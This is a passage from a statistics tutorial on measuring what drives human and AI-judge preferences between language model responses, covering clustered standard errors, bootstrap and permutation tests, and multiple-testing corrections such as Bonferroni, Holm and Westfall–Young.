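The simplest remedy is to average within each unit, as Blumer and colleagues did. Miller recommends this whenever a model answers the same question several times, but shows that the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. More pairs would therefore probably have made the Bouba tests more precise than 100 queries per pair did, although the 50 wordings were also there to measure how much wording matters.

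Averaging gives every unit the same weight, so an annotator with five judgements counts as much as one with 500. The result therefore describes the average annotator rather than the average comparison. Averaging by prompt does not remove the dependence between prompts that the same annotator judged.

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all the rows and correct the uncertainty afterwards. For a win rate, score each comparison s = 1 if the concept's response won and 0 if it lost. Miller's formula is

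SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the overall win rate and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rows in the same cluster. If an annotator's results are mostly above average or mostly below it, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The same idea applies to a regression coefficient β. In a logistic regression, each row contributes the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted probability, multiplied by the row's predictors. *LUCID* (2026), which applies the method to errors in AI reasoning, sums these contributions within each problem before squaring them, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. The method requires the clusters (here, problems) to be independent of one another and numerous enough that none dominates.

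The method underestimates uncertainty when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when the clusters are 11 to 20 language models. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) considers a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly. Software such as *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead.

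Rows can also be grouped in two ways at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political framing by language models, paired each of 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles. Its conclusions did not change when the researchers clustered by both question and profile. Preference data often have this structure, because many annotators judge many of the same prompts.

A mixed-effects model builds the clusters into the regression. For annotators, it could be

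Pr(A wins) = σ(α + (β + bₖ)D + γx),

where bₖ is annotator k's departure from the typical effect of the concept, and the model assumes that these departures follow a bell curve around zero. (D is now +½ if response A shows the concept more and −½ if B does, which leaves the meaning of β unchanged.) The position of bₖ matters. Many researchers add only a separate intercept for each annotator, but in this regression an intercept captures a tendency to choose response A. It does not capture a taste for jokes.

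A model with one random intercept per cluster makes more assumptions than the cluster-robust formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the model assumes the same covariance between rows in every cluster, which is only an approximation if some clusters are much more uniform than others. The cluster-robust formula estimates the variance directly from the data. The paper suggests comparing the two as a check.

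Blumer and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with separate terms for wordings and pairs. Wordings accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in win rates, and pairs for 3% to 42%. These shares cannot be used as ρ in the design effect, because they are shares of a total variance of only about 0.04 to 0.07, whereas a single evenly balanced choice has a variance of 0.25.

### Matching the unit to the claim

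The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. A claim about new prompts needs prompts as clusters, with all their paraphrases and follow-up turns. A claim about new annotators needs annotators as clusters, and a claim about both needs two-way clustering or a mixed model with terms for each. Some of the studies discussed so far have plenty of one unit and very little of another:

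| The claim extends to | Unit | Example | Units available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Item | Names in Blumer and colleagues | 200 |
| New wordings of the question | Wording | The same study | 50 |
| New human judges | Annotator | PRISM | 1,396 |
| New models writing the responses | Model | DSArena | 12 |
| New AI judges | Model | Names in Blumer and colleagues | 5 |

The counts can still overstate how much independent evidence the data contain. All 50 wordings come from one question that a language model paraphrased repeatedly, so they are not a random sample of the ways people ask. DSArena's votes can show whether tables are associated with winning among its 12 models, but they are weak evidence about other models.

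Counting independent observations takes the most care when the judges are AI models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model may be independent draws from that model's distribution, but they are not like answers from different people. A thousand queries to one model can establish which of two names it tends to choose, but not how other models choose. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning sample sizes around distinct prompts or model runs, not rows.

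Adding different models as judges helps less than adding the same number of independent judges would. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight AI judges did worse than one small judge trained on human preferences. The study warns that more AI judges do not necessarily add independent measurements. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was confidently wrong, other AI judges repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

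All five models that Blumer and colleagues tested preferred larger numbers. If the models were a random sample and the test used only the direction of each preference, even this unanimous result would have a p-value of 0.06. Two of the five are Gemini models, so there may be fewer than five independent judges.

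## Bootstrap intervals and permutation tests

The standard errors so far have come from formulas. The two methods in this section instead recalculate a concept's effect on thousands of altered copies of the data. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data and uses the spread of the recalculated effects to estimate the uncertainty. A permutation test scrambles the link between the concept and the judge's choices to show how large an effect chance would produce if the two were not associated.

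### The bootstrap

If researchers could collect the same kind of dataset many times, they would see directly how much Δ varies. They usually have only one, so the bootstrap treats it as a stand-in for the population and samples from it. For one concept, the procedure is:

1. Draw units at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many units as the original. Some units will appear several times and others not at all.
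2. Recompute the controls on the new sample, for example by rescaling the length differences to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Refit the logistic regression.
4. Recompute the Δ win-rate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

For the 400 joke comparisons, where Δ is 12 points, the results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the interval runs from about 2 to 22. Wedgwood and colleagues follow the same steps with single comparisons as units and 1,000 repetitions, but they report the 5th and 95th percentiles, which give a 90% interval. A 90% interval can exclude zero when the p-value is as high as 0.10.

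More bootstrap repetitions make the percentiles more stable but add no information about the judge. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) makes this point about its own 10,000 repetitions. One of its test sets has only 45 questions, so the intervals for that set are wide.

If the comparisons come in clusters, step 1 has to draw whole clusters. Suppose again that 20 annotators judged 20 joke comparisons each, with a correlation of 0.1 within annotators. Drawing annotators instead of comparisons widens the interval for Δ to about −5 to 29. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which tests what a language model's internal states reveal about causal questions, draws whole pairs from its 49 pairs of test items. When it compares two systems, it uses the same drawn pairs for both, so the difference between them doesn't include noise from testing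 them on different items.

Sun and colleagues resample individual comparisons 2,000 times, although 779 users cast the 2,038 votes in DSArena. If every user had cast the average of 2.6 votes, and votes from the same user had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about 8% wider. Most of their findings would easily remain significant, but the number of generated files would not. Its interval in the "joint" column of the earlier results table starts at 1.01, and would start just below 1 if it were 8% wider. The intervals would widen further if a few users had cast dozens of votes each.

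Bootstrap intervals also omit uncertainty from any step that the researcher does not repeat on each resample. *Back to the Future* (2026), which predicts readability scores, keeps its fitted model fixed in all 10,000 repetitions and states that its intervals therefore exclude variation from retraining and feature selection. The Δ intervals of Wedgwood and colleagues have the same limitation, because their procedure refits the regression but not the sparse autoencoder that supplied the concepts.

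### Small samples and rare concepts

Percentile intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few units. A resampled dataset varies slightly less than the population does, and the interval isn't widened to account for estimating the spread from so little data. For an average over 20 clusters with normally distributed results, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 93% of the time, and with 10 clusters about 90%. *Back to the Future* reports a correlation of 0.85 on a dataset of 17 cases, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.98, and even an interval this wide may understate the uncertainty.

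A large dataset can still be a small sample for a particular concept, because only comparisons in which the responses differ on that concept contribute to Δ. For the concepts that Movva and colleagues highlight, the responses differ in 4% to 45% of pairs. The rarest concept, giving substantive information in reply to a question about abortion, has a Δ of +11 points in PRISM. At 4%, a dataset of 1,000 comparisons would have only 40 that contribute to Δ, and the 95% interval would extend about 30 points either side of the estimate.

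With even fewer comparisons, the bootstrap fails. Suppose a concept appears in ten comparisons and wins nine. More than a third of the resampled datasets will omit the loss, and in those the regression has no finite estimate of β. If the concept wins all ten, every resampled dataset has a win rate of 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The exact binomial interval for the win rate is 69% to 100%.

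### The permutation test

A permutation test starts from the null hypothesis. If jokes have no association with the judge's choice, it should make no difference which of the two responses the researcher counts as the joking one. For one concept, the procedure is:

1. Compute the effect on the real data, for example the distance of the win rate from 50%.
2. For each comparison, toss a fair coin. On heads, count the other response as the one that has the concept. Leave the judge's choice as it was.
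3. Recompute the effect in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Count the repetitions with an effect at least as large as the real one, and call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

In the joke example, each swap turns a win into a loss or vice versa, so the 400 swapped comparisons behave like 400 coin tosses. With B = 9,999, about 188 repetitions will have a win rate at least 6 points from 50%, and the p-value will be about 0.019. This agrees with the exact coin-toss calculation for the same data.

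The test works because the real dataset and the swapped ones are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. The real effect is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 effects, and the probability that it is the largest is 1/(B + 1).

This also explains the added 1s in the formula, which count the real data as one of the arrangements. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving them out makes p-values too small by about 1/B. The error is tiny for one test but serious for many. In the paper's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with no effect, using 1,000 permutations per gene. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant under any correction. In a study of 30 independent concepts with no effect and 100 permutations each, at least one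 p-value would be zero about 26% of the time.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains when the formula is exact. The main requirement is that the random permutations all differ from each other and from the original arrangement. Four hundred comparisons have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so repeats are not a practical concern. When there are few arrangements and repeats occur, the formula gives a p-value slightly larger than the exact one, so the test is conservative.

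Exchangeability depends on what the null hypothesis claims. Suppose some of the 20 annotators like jokes and others dislike them, so that the average effect is zero. Swapping single comparisons tests whether jokes matter to anyone, and it will give a p-value below 0.05 about 25% of the time. Those results correctly reject the null hypothesis that jokes matter to no one, but they are false positives if the researcher takes them to show that annotators on average like or dislike jokes. To test the average, the researcher should toss one coin per annotator and, on heads, swap all of that annotator's comparisons. This assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a taste for jokes is as likely as an equally strong distaste.

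In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 100 medical case descriptions, for example by swapping the patient's gender, and drew ten answers from a language model before each edit and ten after. They then pooled the 20 answers for each case and randomly reassigned them to "before" and "after" 10,000 times. In 14 of 24 tests, the edits changed the answers by significantly more than repeated sampling did. But in 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase of roughly the same length, although the tests against paraphrases also used different statistics. Rejecting exchangeability therefore established that the answers changed when the text changed, but not that gender, or any other intended difference, was the reason.

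### Bootstrap results are not a null distribution

Bootstrap results are centred on the estimated effect, which is 12 points for jokes, while permutation results are centred on zero. Their histograms otherwise look much alike, so it is easy to use one as if it were the other.

About half of the bootstrap results will be at least as large as the observed effect, whether that effect is 2 points, 12 or 50. A researcher may mistakenly report this fraction as p ≈ 0.5, but it contains no information about whether the effect is real. The opposite mistake is to report the middle 95% of the permutation results as a confidence interval. For jokes, that interval would run from about −10 to +10 and exclude the estimate.

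There are two valid ways to get an approximate p-value from the bootstrap. One is to find the share of results on the opposite side of zero from the estimated effect and double it to allow for effects in either direction. For jokes the share is about 0.8%, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. The other is to subtract 12 from every result, which moves the centre to zero, and then find the share at least 12 points from zero. The two methods agree closely when the bootstrap distribution is symmetric but can differ when it is skewed, as it often is in small samples.

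For some measures, Yang and colleagues count the bootstrap results on the wrong side of zero and don't double the count, because they predicted the direction. They use 1,000 repetitions and a threshold of 0.05/12, so an effect is significant if at most four of the 1,000 results fall on the wrong side. Whether a borderline effect is significant can therefore depend on the random seed. More repetitions would fix that, but the p-value would still be approximate, because the bootstrap doesn't simulate the null hypothesis.

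### Why plain shuffling fails when length matters

The judge in the earlier example ignores lists and picks the longer response 60% of the time. In 800 of 1,000 comparisons, the longer response has the list, so responses with a list win 56% of the time. Randomly swapping the list labels within each pair assigns the list to the longer response only half the time, so the swapped win rates are centred on 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Fewer than one in 5,000 of them will be as far from 50% as the real 56%.

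The test correctly rejected the hypothesis that lists and choices are unrelated, but the researcher wanted to know whether they are related among responses of the same length. The swapping destroyed the link between lists and length as well as the one between lists and choices, so the real dataset is not exchangeable with the swapped ones even though lists don't affect the judge's choices.

Using the length-controlled Δ as the effect solves only part of the problem. Both the real and the swapped estimates are then centred on zero, but the real one is less precise because it requires separating the effect of lists from that of length, and the swapped ones don't. If all length differences are the same size, the real estimate's standard error is 1.25 times as large, and comparing it with the swapped estimates gives a false positive rate of about 12% instead of 5%. At the Bonferroni threshold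 for 30 concepts (0.05/30), the rate is about seven times what it should be. Dividing each estimate by its own standard error before comparing them largely corrects this, if the regression describes the effect of length correctly.

### The conditional randomization test

A more general remedy keeps the link between the concept and length but breaks any direct link between the concept and the choice. In the list example, the researcher would assign the list to the longer response with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The longer response won 600 of the 1,000 comparisons, so responses assigned the list would win about 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560 times. The win rates under reassignment would centre on 56%, so the observed 56% is no longer surprising.

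This is a conditional randomization test. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2024) applies it to surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes. The null hypothesis is that the choice does not depend on one attribute once the others are fixed. The researcher redraws that attribute B times from its distribution given the others, recomputes the effect each time, and calculates the p-value with the same (b + 1)/(B + 1) formula.

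The test assumes this distribution is known. It doesn't require a model of how people choose, a minimum sample size, or independent answers. The researcher can measure the effect in any way, including with a machine-learning model, because the same calculation is applied to the real and redrawn data. A poor choice of measure reduces the test's power but does not make false positives more likely.

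In a survey, the researchers know the distribution because they created it. Ham and colleagues reanalysed a 2015 study by Hainmueller and Hopkins in which 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of hypothetical immigrants and chose whom to admit. The computer assigned most of the nine attributes independently, with a few restrictions. For example, an immigrant fleeing persecution could come only from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia, and a doctor had to have at least two years of college. The redrawn profiles must follow the same restrictions.

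Hainmueller and Hopkins had found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. A standard test of the average difference between Mexican and European immigrants gave a p-value of 0.27, while the conditional randomization test gave 0.042, using a regression that lets the effect of country vary with the other attributes. The largest interactions were with education and previous trips to the United States, including illegal entry. When the researchers used only the main effect of country, the p-value was 0.082. It fell to 0.019 when they added a measure of how much respondents favoured their own ethnic group, which was available for 1,135 of them.

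These results don't contradict the original study, because an attribute can matter to some people or in some combinations and still have almost no effect on average. But the evidence is not strong. With B = 2,000, a p-value of 0.042 means that 83 redraws matched or exceeded the observed effect, and a second run with new random draws would have about a one in ten chance of giving a p-value above 0.05. The test also doesn't show which immigrants people preferred, or by how much.

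In the 2022 preprint of the paper, Ham and colleagues report a more striking contrast from a study of 1,583 people choosing between political candidates. For congressional candidates, the average effect of gender was close to zero, with a p-value of about 0.9, while the conditional randomization test gave one just under 0.03. The largest interactions involved the candidate's party and the respondent's own politics. The same could easily happen in preference data. If half the annotators like jokes and half dislike them, Δ will be near zero, and a test based on Δ will usually miss an effect that matters for personalised chatbots.

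Concepts in preference datasets are rarely assigned at random, so the researcher usually has to estimate the probability that each response in a pair is the one with the concept, given its length and any other controls. If that estimate is wrong, the p-value can be wrong too. The method requires a model of the responses instead of a model of the judge, which helps most when the responses are easier to study. They often are, because a developer can generate thousands of extra pairs without paying anyone to judge them.

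Another option is to construct pairs in which the concept varies and other properties don't. Blumer and colleagues did this for their numbers and names, and checked whether the regression fitted to the original pairs could predict the new win rates. Its predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names. That is reassuring about the regression, but holding everything else constant is much easier in a three-digit number than in a page of advice.

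### How many permutations are enough

The smallest p-value that B permutations can produce is 1/(B + 1), when no permuted effect is as large as the real one. With 99 permutations, no concept can have a p-value below 0.01, however strong its effect. A Bonferroni correction for m tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/m, so significance is possible only if

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/m, or B ≥ 20m − 1.

| Tests | Threshold | Fewest permutations per test |
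|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 12, as in each group of tests in Yang and colleagues | 0.0042 | 239 |
| 30, as in the search that ended with jokes | 0.0017 | 599 |
| 183, as in Blumer and colleagues | 0.00027 | 3,659 |

Blumer and colleagues used t-tests, which have no such limit. If they had used permutation tests with 1,000 permutations each, none of their 183 results could have been significant, including the preference for larger numbers.

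The minimum is also too few in practice, because one unlucky permutation is enough to miss an effect. Suppose a concept would have a p-value of 0.0005 with unlimited permutations, well below the threshold for 30 tests. With 599 permutations, there is a 26% chance that at least one matches the real effect, which would make the concept non-significant. With 9,999 permutations, the concept is almost certain to be significant, because about 5 matches are expected and up to 15 are allowed. A researcher short of computing time could run a few hundred permutations for every concept and thousands more for those with very few matches, as long as the final p-value comes from a fresh set of permutations. The maximum-statistic method, covered in the next section, avoids the limit by permuting all the concepts together.

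Running more permutations cannot make up for too little data. A concept that appears in ten comparisons and wins all ten has a two-sided p-value of 2/2¹⁰, or 0.00195, because only two of the 1,024 possible arrangements are that extreme. This is above the threshold for 30 tests, so the concept cannot be significant. Likewise, a test that swaps whole annotators needs at least 11 of them for any concept to pass the threshold for 30 tests, and at least 13 for 183 tests.

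## Bonferroni, Holm and the choice of family

Suppose a researcher tests thirty concepts at a threshold of 0.05, and none of them is associated with the judge's choice. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the expected number of false positives is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

The average of 1.5 false positives holds even when the tests are related, but the 79% chance of at least one does not. In a simulation from August 2026 in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, four simulated language models with the same true accuracy answered the same 400 questions, and a test compared each of the six pairs. Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time, but these tests did so in only 19% of 2,000 repetitions. A model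 that gets lucky on the questions looks better than several others at once, so false positives tend to occur together.

Concepts can overlap in the same way. If responses with headings usually have bulleted lists too, a dataset where headings have a high win rate by chance tends to show a high win rate for lists as well. The average number of false positives is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer datasets.

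The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests that the researcher treats together. A method has weak control of the FWER if it keeps this probability below a chosen level, usually 0.05, when no concept in the family has an association. Strong control is more useful. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* defines it as keeping the FWER below that level whichever null hypotheses are true.

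### Bonferroni

With m tests and a target FWER of α, the Bonferroni correction treats a concept as significant if its p-value is at most α/m. For thirty concepts the threshold is 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The joke example's p-value of 0.016 is about ten times that, so it is not significant after correction.

The proof uses the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose m₀ of the m concepts have no association with the choice. Each of these has a probability of at most α/m of passing the threshold by luck, so

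FWER ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent. The sum in the middle is an upper limit on the average number of false positives, and dependence between tests doesn't change that average. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the average, because every dataset with a false positive adds at least one to the count. Bonferroni therefore limits the average number of false positives as well as the FWER, as Frane (2019) points out in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*.

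Dependence between the tests affects how conservative the correction is. For thirty independent tests of concepts with no effect, the FWER after correction is 4.9%, close to the 5% target. If the thirty concepts were copies of one another, it would be only 0.17%. In the simulation with six related tests, it was 4.2%.

The proof allows dependence between tests, but it requires every p-value to be valid. Bonferroni therefore doesn't correct for p-values that ignore dependence between rows. In the earlier example, 20 annotators judged 20 joke comparisons each, and the correct standard error was 1.7 times the naive one. If a researcher uses the naive standard error to test thirty such concepts, none with any effect, each has about a 6.5% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold instead of 0.17%. The probability of at least one false positive is then about 87%, despite the correction.

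### Holm's step-down rule

Bonferroni counts all thirty concepts even when some of them obviously have an effect and can no longer produce a false positive. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, removes this waste:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That concept and all those after it are not significant.

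The proof again starts with the m₀ concepts that have no association. By the union bound, the probability that any of them has a p-value of α/m₀ or lower is at most α. If none does, the rule makes no false positives. Only the m − m₀ concepts with a real association can come before the first of them in the list, so if the rule reaches that concept, at least m₀ concepts remain, including that one. The threshold is then at most α/m₀, which is below the concept's p-value, so the rule stops. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method works under any dependence between the tests.

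The table applies both methods to ten concepts. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 for all of them.

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.0011 | 0.0056 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.0052 | 0.0063 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 0.0061 | 0.0071 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.034 | 0.0125 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
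| 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0.21 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.62 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.62 |

Without correction, eight concepts are significant. Bonferroni keeps two and Holm keeps four, stopping at 0.012.

A reader can compare an adjusted p-value with the original threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies each p-value by m and caps the result at 1. Holm's adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and raises any result lower than the one before it to match. Aickin and Gensler (1996) published this version of Holm's method in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* because they suspected that researchers had neglected the method for lack of p-values to report.

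The raising step can give different comparisons the same adjusted p-value. *evalci* reanalyses nine language models' published scores on a 14,042-question test. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant. All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although the gaps are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. Adjusted p-values are therefore a poor guide to which of two concepts has more evidence.

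Holm's method finds everything that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four effects are very large, two are moderate and four are zero. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Holm's method. If only one or two concepts have an effect, the two methods hardly differ.

Holm's looser thresholds can change a borderline result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* also compares six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differ significantly without correction, and three do after either Bonferroni or Holm. When the paper reanalyses the data with a mixed-effects model, one of those three has a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. It would still be significant under Holm, whose threshold for the third-smallest p-value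 is 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

Holm recommended replacing Bonferroni wherever researchers used it for tests. But Bonferroni also limits the average number of false positives, which Holm's rule does not, and it extends easily to confidence intervals. Holm notes that his procedure can't produce narrower intervals than Bonferroni's. In the joke example, the Bonferroni interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 64% when jokes are one of thirty concepts, compared with 51% to 61% for jokes alone. If a researcher computes such an interval for each of the thirty concepts, the probability that all thirty intervals contain their true values is at least 95%.

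### Using the correlation between concepts

Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst possible dependence because they look only at the p-values. The Westfall–Young method measures the dependence in the data. For preference comparisons it works like this:

1. Compute a test statistic for each concept, for example how many standard errors its win rate is from 50%, ignoring the sign.
2. For each comparison, toss a fair coin. On heads, reverse the judge's choice. Leave the record of which response shows which concept as it was.
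3. Recompute the statistic for every concept and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each concept, count the repetitions in which the largest statistic was at least as large as that concept's real one, and call this number b. The adjusted p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Each coin toss applies to all the concepts at once, so concepts that occur together in the real data have correlated chance effects in the scrambled data. The largest of thirty closely correlated statistics is usually smaller than the largest of thirty unrelated ones, so the method sets a lower threshold for significance.

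Comparing every concept with the maximum also means that more tests don't require more permutations. Nineteen permutations can give an adjusted p-value of 0.05 however many concepts there are, although a stable answer still requires a few thousand.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives an extreme case in which the tests fall into groups of exact copies and the ideal threshold depends only on the number of groups. Thirty concepts in ten groups of three would have a threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.0051, about three times Bonferroni's 0.0017.

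Real concept lists contain some near-copies. For example, the PRISM concepts of Movva and colleagues include not mentioning being an AI, not self-identifying as a conversational assistant and avoiding the phrase "As an AI". But the researchers kept their sparse autoencoder small to avoid redundancy, so most of the concepts probably overlap much less, and the gain over Bonferroni would be modest.

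Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, the method's threshold approaches the best possible single threshold. They assume that tests depend on each other only within fairly small groups and that real effects are rare. In some preference datasets real effects are common, and a step-down version, which drops concepts already found significant as Holm's method does, can detect more of them.

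Strong control also requires subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of concepts without effects have the same joint distribution whether or not the other concepts have effects. Reversing choices at random removes the effect of length along with every other effect, so this version has the same weakness as plain shuffling when the test controls for length. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) adapts the method to regression by dividing each coefficient by a robust standard error and replacing permutations with a bootstrap. The adapted method controls the FWER only approximately.

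### How many concepts pass in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction within each dataset. The table shows how many concepts were significantly related to preference. HH-RLHF contains comparisons made to train a helpful and harmless assistant, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture used to train an open language model.

| Dataset | Concepts tested | Threshold | Significant | Share |
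|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | 22 | 0.0023 | 7 | 32% |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 0.0016 | 29 | 94% |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 0.0021 | 15 | 63% |
| PRISM | 23 | 0.0022 | 13 | 57% |
| Reddit | 25 | 0.0020 | 12 | 48% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 0.0031 | 7 | 44% |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 0.0026 | 15 | 79% |

In total, 98 of 160 concepts passed. If the p-values are valid, the average number of false positives is at most 0.05 per dataset and 0.35 across all seven, so nearly all 98 associations should be real. Uncorrected testing would allow up to 8 false positives on average (160 × 0.05).

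The shares can't show that Community Alignment's annotators have more preferences than LMArena's users, because Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets and more comparisons make smaller effects detectable. Judging by the order of the published list, Community Alignment's two non-significant concepts have Δ win-rates of +2 and 0 points, while a concept at +1 point was significant. The Tulu list seems to contain a similar reversal, with a concept at +4 points significant and one at +10 not. Both reversals fit the suspicion that the significance marks come from the graded regression.

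### Dropping concepts before the test

Each autoencoder produced 32 features, but the thresholds in the table correct for only 16 to 31 tests because the researchers dropped features they couldn't describe reliably. For each description, a language model read 300 pairs that had not been used to write it and marked which response in each pair fitted it better. The researchers excluded the feature if these marks did not correlate significantly with the feature's values. On LMArena, this removed ten features and raised the threshold from 0.0016 to 0.0023.

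This filter selects which features to test without using the judges' choices. If a feature has no association with those choices, it still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 after passing the filter, because a good description doesn't make a small p-value more likely. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which describes software for comparing gene activity, states the exact condition that, under the null hypothesis, the test statistic must be independent of whatever the filter measures.

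The filter is slightly lenient because the researchers kept the best of five descriptions per feature but corrected only for the number of features. A few weak descriptions may therefore have passed. A weak description could give a concept a misleading name, but it wouldn't make the concept's association with the choices look stronger. By the same logic, a researcher can safely drop rare concepts, as long as the decision depends only on how often they occur.

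Filtering concepts by the same choices used to test them can inflate the FWER. Suppose thirty concepts without effect have 400 comparisons each, and the researcher keeps only those with a win rate at least 3 points from 50%. About seven will survive. If the researcher then applies Bonferroni for seven tests instead of thirty, the FWER is about 20%.

Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, found that some published combinations of filter and test lose control of false positives in this way. *Filtering, FDR and power* describes a genetics study that used an effect-size filter, which lengthened its list of findings from 22 genes to 65. A laboratory check of 33 genes on the longer list confirmed only 26, although the nominal share of false findings was 5%.

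### Which tests belong together

All of these methods need a value for m, which researchers set by choosing which tests belong to the family. A family could contain only the concepts tested on one dataset, or every combination of concept, judge, dataset and subgroup. Blumer and colleagues put all 183 tests into one family, while Movva and colleagues treated each dataset as a separate family. If Movva and colleagues had combined their seven datasets, the threshold would have been 0.05/160, or 0.00031.

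The annotators of Community Alignment reported their age, country, education, gender and politics. For each concept and each of these five groupings, the researchers fitted one regression in which the concept has the same effect on everyone and another in which the effect can differ between groups. They then used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the second regression improved the fit by more than its extra coefficients would by chance. The null hypothesis is that the concept's effect is the same in every group.

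They list 17 significant differences after a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts (about 31). The printed p-values appear to be unadjusted, because the largest is 0.0015, just below the corrected threshold of 0.05/31 = 0.0016, whereas adjusted values could be as high as 0.05. With five groupings there were about 155 tests, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.00032.

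| Grouping | Listed as significant | Still significant over 155 tests | Differences that fail, with p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | none |
| Country | 5 | 3 | sustainability (0.00047), technology (0.0013) |
| Education | 4 | 3 | technology (0.00072) |
| Gender | 2 | 1 | well-being and relaxation (0.00039) |
| Politics | 5 | 3 | technology (0.00045), food (0.0015) |

Six of the 17 would fail, and all six would still fail under Holm's rule over the 155 tests. The strongest results remain significant under any plausible family. For example, the p-value for political differences over cultural and spiritual reflections is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

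The regressions behind this table contain no term for the annotator, which may be a bigger problem than the choice between a family of 31 tests and one of 155. A person's politics or country is the same in every comparison that person judges, so if annotators differ in how much they dislike sustainability, a few strong dislikes in one political group can look like a political difference. Movva and colleagues estimate elsewhere that the sustainability coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. If each annotator judged 200 comparisons, the standard error of a group difference would be about 1.8 times what these regressions assume. That would cast doubt on more of the 17 results than the wider family does, and no correction for multiple tests can fix it.

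### Narrow and wide families

The case for separate families is that each grouping addresses a separate question. A researcher comparing older and younger annotators has no obvious reason to demand stronger evidence just because a colleague also looked at education. Wide families can also encourage researchers to split a project into small papers, since a team that analyses seven datasets in one paper would face a stricter threshold than seven teams with one dataset each. Taken to its limit, the argument for wide families would require correcting for every test anyone has run on the data.

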